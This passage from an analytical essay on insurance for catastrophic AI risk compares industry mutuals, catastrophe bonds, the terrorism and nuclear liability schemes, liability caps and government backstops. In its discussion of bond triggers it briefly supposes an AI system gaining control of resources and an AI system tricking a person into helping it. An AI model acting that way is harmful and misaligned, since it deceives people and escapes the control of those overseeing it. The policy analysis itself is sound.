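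The clubs also jointly own a reinsurer, Hydra. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance* explains that Hydra keeps each club's assets in a separate account, so one club's losses can't use up another's money. This prevents the kind of transfer the motor policyholders suffered in the earlier example.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 automated employment decisions a year, so that careful companies could not stay out. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that. Victims would not have to prove fault.

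Compulsory membership would deal with adverse selection, but sharing losses between sectors would give less protection than it appears to, because a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model. If that model failed, each sector's pool would need money from the other two just when they had claims of their own. Grouping the pools by model provider would make this dependence easier to see, but the pools would then have to share losses across providers to gain anything.

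Trout and colleagues propose a different mutual, in which the frontier developers insure one another against catastrophes. Their main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear utilities own. Regulators require at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each reactor site after an accident, and only NEIL currently provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This insurance pays for work on the members' own sites. Claims from the public go to American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurers and reinsurers. NEIL is therefore better evidence of how a mutual can supervise its members than of how it would pay for harm to outsiders.

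A mutual of developers would also be very small. Suppose each member has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that uses up its whole limit. The table shows the square-root price per dollar of cover in a mutual that can pay every claim. The last row is for a mutual with as many members as the American nuclear liability scheme has reactors.

| Members | Failures independent | Half of each member's risk shared by all | All fail together |
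|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 95 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

Pooling five developers with independent failures would cut the price by more than half. If half of each developer's risk came from a common cause, such as an attack that works on every model, a pool of five would save less than a tenth, and a pool of 95 would save only about a fifth.

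Monitoring could do more, because it can lower the chance of failure itself. Under the square-root rule, cutting every member's chance of failure from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000 halves the price in every row of the last column, where pooling saves nothing.

The nuclear record gives some reason to think a mutual can monitor its members well. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains that NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once helped get a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But federal regulators were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from the industry's own efforts. Utilities also had little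 to lose by showing one another how they ran their reactors, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. If the members of an AI mutual voted on one another's safety rules, they might settle on rules that are easy for everyone to meet.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that no such insurer will form on its own. Trout recommends a narrow legal mandate requiring the few largest developers to insure catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual. The mandate would bar them from using their own captive insurers, because no outsider's money would depend on how well a captive monitored them.

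### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up cash before any disaster occurs. A separate legal entity holds the cash in safe assets and pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified disaster occurs, the entity uses some or all of the cash to pay for losses; otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the bond is fully collateralised, the buyer of the cover need not worry that the seller will run out of money, and no other line of insurance can claim the same assets.

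Full collateral is expensive because an ordinary insurer can use the same dollar of capital to back many independent policies. Trout and colleagues report that these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

Reti and Weil proposed bonds for AI in January 2026. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, equal to that loss plus four to six times as much for bearing the risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would still be at most a tenth of the $50 billion at which private cover for AI seems likely to run out.

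These figures offer a rough check on the distortions used earlier. For a bond with a 2 percent chance of total loss, the square-root rule gives a price of 14 percent, while the Wang transform fitted to the motor book gives about 5 percent. The multiples of 2 to 5 that Reti and Weil take from past catastrophe bonds would give 6 to 12 percent, which is between the two. The shared failure in the worked calculation is 20 times rarer than a total loss on this bond, so these multiples can't simply be applied to it.

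There is not yet an agreed trigger for an AI bond. A hurricane bond can pay out at a set wind speed, but a model can give bad advice for months without a single measurement that marks the start of a disaster. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. Payment after a court award would be accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some amount, would be quick but could miss the losses that matter. An index of AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but a developer would get less reward for being safer than its rivals. They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms liability. One reader replied that the hard cases remain, for example when an AI system tricks a person into helping it.

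Reti and Weil would also vary each developer's coupon with an independent safety index. They argue that investors refusing to buy at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed, though investors might equally refuse because they distrusted the trigger. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their systems than bondholders do, so somebody would still have to assess each risk at considerable cost.

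Catastrophe bonds mainly change who supplies the assets and what they charge. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares, so investors would want a higher coupon or have to pay for a hedge.

### Terrorism: a government behind the insurers

Before 11 September 2001, American commercial property and liability policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Because lenders often require insurance, the exclusions held up major building projects and grounded aircraft, according to Trout and colleagues.

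Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most commercial lines, and the government shares their losses if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in those lines. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in terrorism losses would pay its $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all. The government would pay the other $640 million.

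The Treasury charges no premium for this promise, but it can recover money afterwards. If the industry's own payments fall short of a set amount ($58.7 billion in 2026), the Treasury must collect 140 percent of certain payments through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover.

Terrorism cover has stayed widely available and cheap. Insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, which is between 1 and 2 percent of all premiums in the eligible lines and roughly the insured cost of the September 11 attacks. The record shows that a backstop can keep insurers in a market, but not how well it would pay, because the Treasury had not certified any act of terrorism by the end of 2025.

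A government can take on this risk cheaply because it does not have to hold capital in advance. After a shared failure, it can borrow and spread the loss over many years. In the worked calculation, full cover in a large pool cost 0.041 per policy, while an insurer with assets of only 0.02 charged 0.0103. If a government paid every claim beyond those assets and charged its expected loss of 0.98 × 0.001, the total price would be about 0.011, or $11,300 for $1 million of cover instead of $41,300. The shared failure would be no less likely or severe, and taxpayers would bear nearly all of the loss without receiving the margin that investors would have demanded.

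Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The deductible and the insurers' 20 percent share reduce this problem, and Congress has raised the program's threshold from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million today. But Congress has also had to renew the program, originally a three-year measure, four times, and it now runs to the end of 2027.

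The program would not help much after an AI failure, because a defective update is not an act of terrorism and the program excludes professional liability, which would include many claims over bad advice from AI. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, was set up in 1993 after bombings by the Provisional IRA had driven reinsurers away. It has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, so a government can extend such a scheme to a digital cause. An AI scheme, however, would need to cover accidents.

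### Nuclear power: an industry behind each operator

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a layered scheme for claims from the public after a reactor accident. The amount for the industry's layer is higher in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 figures than the roughly $13 billion some accounts still give.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers |
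| Industry assessment | About $15 billion | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors |
| Possible surcharge | About $0.75 billion | Up to $7.9 million for each reactor |
| Losses above these | No fixed amount | Congress decides what to do |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the industry's layer a self-insurance system. Reactor owners pay nothing into it until an accident somewhere exceeds the first $500 million, and then they share the excess equally. Nobody has to hold $15 billion before then. This saves a lot of money in layers that losses rarely reach, where holding capital can cost more than the price of the risk. In the last row, Congress has committed to consider further relief but not to pay a particular sum, which is less than many descriptions suggest.

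The largest test so far was the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. Insurers have since had decades to inspect plants. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22 cents per dollar. Reti and Weil's AI bonds would cost 10 to 14 cents per dollar, about 45 to 65 times as much. The gap reflects a guess about AI as well as a difference in risk, but it gives some idea of how much cheaper cover can become once insurers believe they understand a hazard.

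Price-Anderson also determines which policy pays for a nuclear accident. Because the scheme covers these accidents, all other American property and liability policies exclude them. A nuclear accident therefore can't produce claims in several lines of insurance at once, whereas an AI failure could. More insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, but no comparable scheme covers the excluded losses.

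Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower for AI catastrophes, with private insurers and the industry in the lower layers and the government above them. They call its proportions illustrative. CSIS reads it as roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. With a $20 billion pool, a $50 billion failure would leave the government to pay $29.5 billion.

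The difficulty is again the number of members. A $15 billion assessment comes to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, but $3 billion for each of five developers. If the developer whose model failed went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, probably while their shares were falling. If the cause was a weakness common to all their models, each would also face claims of its own. An assessment after the event relies on members' promises to pay instead of capital held in advance, and members would be least able to pay after the kind of failure the scheme is meant to cover.

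*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) nevertheless considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. A reactor accident happens at a known site and releases measurable radiation, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an AI incident. The latter paper describes Europe's nuclear scheme, the Paris Convention, which also has three tiers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American total, so a layered scheme can last for decades without being large.

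### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

An insurer can price only the claims that the law allows. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes special rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer's liability for them would have three features, all taken from nuclear law.

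Liability would be strict, meaning that claimants would not have to prove fault, so a court could no longer raise every insurer's claims at once by changing what counts as negligence. More claims would also succeed from the start.

The developer's liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Insurers that cover deployers could then charge about 0.010 per policy, the cost of independent failures in the worked calculation. But the shared failure would become a single claim on the developer, far above any coverage limit it could buy. Trout and colleagues also point out that exclusive liability usually decides only whom victims may sue. The developer could still try to recover money from deployers afterwards, so their insurers would again face some correlated claims.

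Exclusive liability may weaken a deployer's reasons to be careful. Trout replies that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply, and that deployers have less influence as systems become more autonomous. This seems right for a defect in the model, but is less convincing when a deployer gives an agent access to a power grid without checking what the agent can do there.

Finally, the liability would have a cap. A cap makes an otherwise prohibitive premium affordable. It also bounds the largest possible loss, and a bounded loss is one of the six tests of insurability that AI fails. Trout argues that a cap well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make the developer answer for more harm than it does now, because a company without insurance can't pay more than it owns. This is Trout's reply to the objection that a developer would ignore any harm above the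 cap. Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

That reply works only if someone sells the insurance. If private cover runs out at around $50 billion, a developer could not insure a $200 billion liability without money from the industry or the government. The American nuclear scheme avoids this mismatch by capping liability at the amount the insurers and the industry can provide, but this leaves losses above the cap to Congress or the victims.

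### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owes more than it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and, each year, a 0.2 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A safety measure that halved this chance would be worth an average of $500 million a year to the public, but only $50 million to the developer, because it can lose at most $50 billion. The developer would therefore turn down the measure if it cost $100 million a year. If the law required the developer to insure $200 billion of the harm, the measure would reduce expected claims by $200 million a year, and the developer would gain by adopting it, provided the insurer noticed and lowered the premium accordingly.

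Insurance creates moral hazard, and Trout argues in a 2025 article that it is useful as regulation only when the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for this. Critics cite cases where insurers underpriced risks to win business or rewarded box-ticking. CSIS adds that cyber insurance matured without good ways to verify what customers were doing. Trout expects better results for rare catastrophes at a few large companies, where one specialised insurer has a great deal to lose and no competitor to undercut it. Nuclear insurers are nearly the only example of this arrangement.

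Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. Gabriel Weil, the co-author of the bond proposal, proposes that courts add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. For example, suppose a way of deploying a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 million. If courts added $100 million to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer's expected extra payment would also be $1 million, and it would pay while it still had the money. Weil and colleagues also recommend wider use of punitive damages for catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

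In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections. Punitive damages of this kind would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably signal a disaster may be hard to find. Juries would estimate the connection between the two inconsistently, and developers might respond to such an uncertain penalty by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. Insurers would face a further problem, because a jury's guess about something that did not happen could raise the cost of one accident from $10 million to $110 million. Some American states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages.

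As an alternative, Trout would make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, in return for a promise to cover disasters that private insurers can't. The government set a similar fee for nuclear plants crudely, by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. To set the AI fee, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. The survey would pay people whose answers turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a company's answers when it set that company's fee.

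This would improve on the nuclear fee, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred, which is also the problem Weil's juries face. The survey rewards experts for giving honest opinions, but they can all make the same mistake. A fee based mainly on the amount of computing in a training run would also resemble the old charge based on a reactor's power. Trout concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay after a disaster that threatened everyone's survival.

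The strongest argument for charging in advance is that the public already carries much of this risk. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a critical industry after a catastrophe. Developers can count on that help without paying for it or accepting any conditions. In return for a formal backstop, the government could require premiums, security measures and access for inspectors. A backstop with premiums that varied with risk would create less moral hazard than the unspoken guarantee, but one that charged no premiums, like the terrorism program, might create more.

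### Which arrangement comes first

Leung and colleagues compare six structures for covering a failure at a foundation model provider and rank them by how soon they expect each to form.

| Order | Structure | What it would change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers' promises to cover customers' claims | Moves some legal costs to the provider | Providers will not accept open-ended liability |
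| 2 | Use of several models by each business | Reduces dependence on one provider | The second supplier needs real capacity |
| 3 | Captives, risk retention groups and mutuals | Keeps routine losses with members, who buy cover above them | Members need similar risks |
| 4 | Reinsurance pool | Spreads the loss across insurers | It is hard to define who belongs |
| 5 | Catastrophe bonds | Brings in capital from investors | No accepted trigger |
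| 6 | Government backstop | Covers losses too large for private capital | Political cost, and the greatest moral hazard |

The ranking is a forecast and is little guide to merit. The arrangements at the top come early because businesses can adopt them by contract, but they do the least about a failure that hits everyone. The third is awkward because companies with similar AI systems are the easiest to insure together but also the most likely to use the same model.

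Events have not always followed this order. Shipowners formed clubs because insurers turned them away, and Congress backed terrorism insurance about a year after the September 11 attacks. But the Price-Anderson Act became law before any large commercial reactor had opened in the United States, because companies would not build reactors without it. A government backstop for AI could therefore come earlier than sixth if developers or their customers refused to proceed without insurance, though so far they have not refused.

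CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop now and put it into effect in stages. First, the government would build a database of AI incidents so that insurers could estimate how often losses happen. State and federal officials would then identify which losses businesses cannot insure. Congress would decide the size of the federal layer only after these steps, and that layer would cover losses above what the industry pays. The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Merck's dispute over the meaning of "war" took years, and a dispute over an undefined "AI catastrophe" could take longer.

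The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But even a guarantee that never pays out changes what companies do, and a developer that expected free federal cover could take more risk from the day the law passed. Staging would postpone this effect, and a risk-based charge for the federal layer would reduce it. Data on everyday incidents would be of little use in setting that charge, however, because they contain so little information about shared failures.
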